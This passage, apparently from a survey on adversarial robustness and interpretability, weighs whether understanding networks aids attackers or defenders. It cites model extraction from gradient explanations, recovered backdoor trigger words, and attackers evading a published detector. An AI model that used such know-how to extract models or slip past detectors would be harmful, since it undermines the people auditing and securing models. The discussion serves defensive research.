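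The attacker has no advantage over the auditor with the simple linear classifier at the start of this section. Both can use the same sum, which shows that the score can move by at most 5.9, so any photograph whose score is more than 5.9 from the threshold is safe from input changes of the size considered. In a deep network, the inputs interact, so no such sum gives the exact worst case, and the attacker has the advantage again.

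### Whether interpretability helps attackers or defenders

Better ways to understand networks could help both attackers and defenders. Tramèr and colleagues provide some evidence that they could help attackers. They found that complicated defences often depended on only one or two important parts, and that aiming at those parts made attacks simpler and stronger. But their knowledge came from papers and source code, and concerned how people had designed the defences rather than what features a network had learned.

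Pearce and colleagues used readable weights to design a faint pattern that fooled a digit classifier. This shows that interpretability can lead directly to an attack, though the gradient would probably have led to one too.

A service takes a more practical risk when it explains its outputs to users. If it shows a gradient map next to each score, an attacker can learn from one query what would otherwise take over 150,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues cite Milli and colleagues, who showed that access to gradients is enough to make a nearly exact copy of a two-layer ReLU network. Fenaux and colleagues include explaining a model's outputs among the kinds of transparency that can conflict with security.

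On the other hand, attackers already do very well without understanding the network, so they have less to gain from understanding it than defenders do. An attack that cuts accuracy from 94.78 per cent to zero can't improve much. Defenders need to know why a network fails before they can repair it or judge what else might go wrong. They can use evidence such as the stray edge pixels that Pearce and colleagues found and the trigger words that Khilar recovered.

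Robustness and readability may even support each other. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that adversarial training made the weights of their digit-recognition network more localized and easier to interpret, while reducing its error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from one small network tested against a one-step attack.

An auditor who publishes a detector also lets attackers practise evading it. Attackers can evade Khilar's method, much as they learned to get around defences that hid gradients.

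On balance, the evidence suggests that defenders gain more than attackers, though it is indirect because these studies measure attacks and audits separately. Defenders' advantage should be greatest when they have access that attackers lack, as when a company studies its own weights in detail but gives outsiders neither the weights nor the gradients. With open weights, both sides can use the same tools, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.
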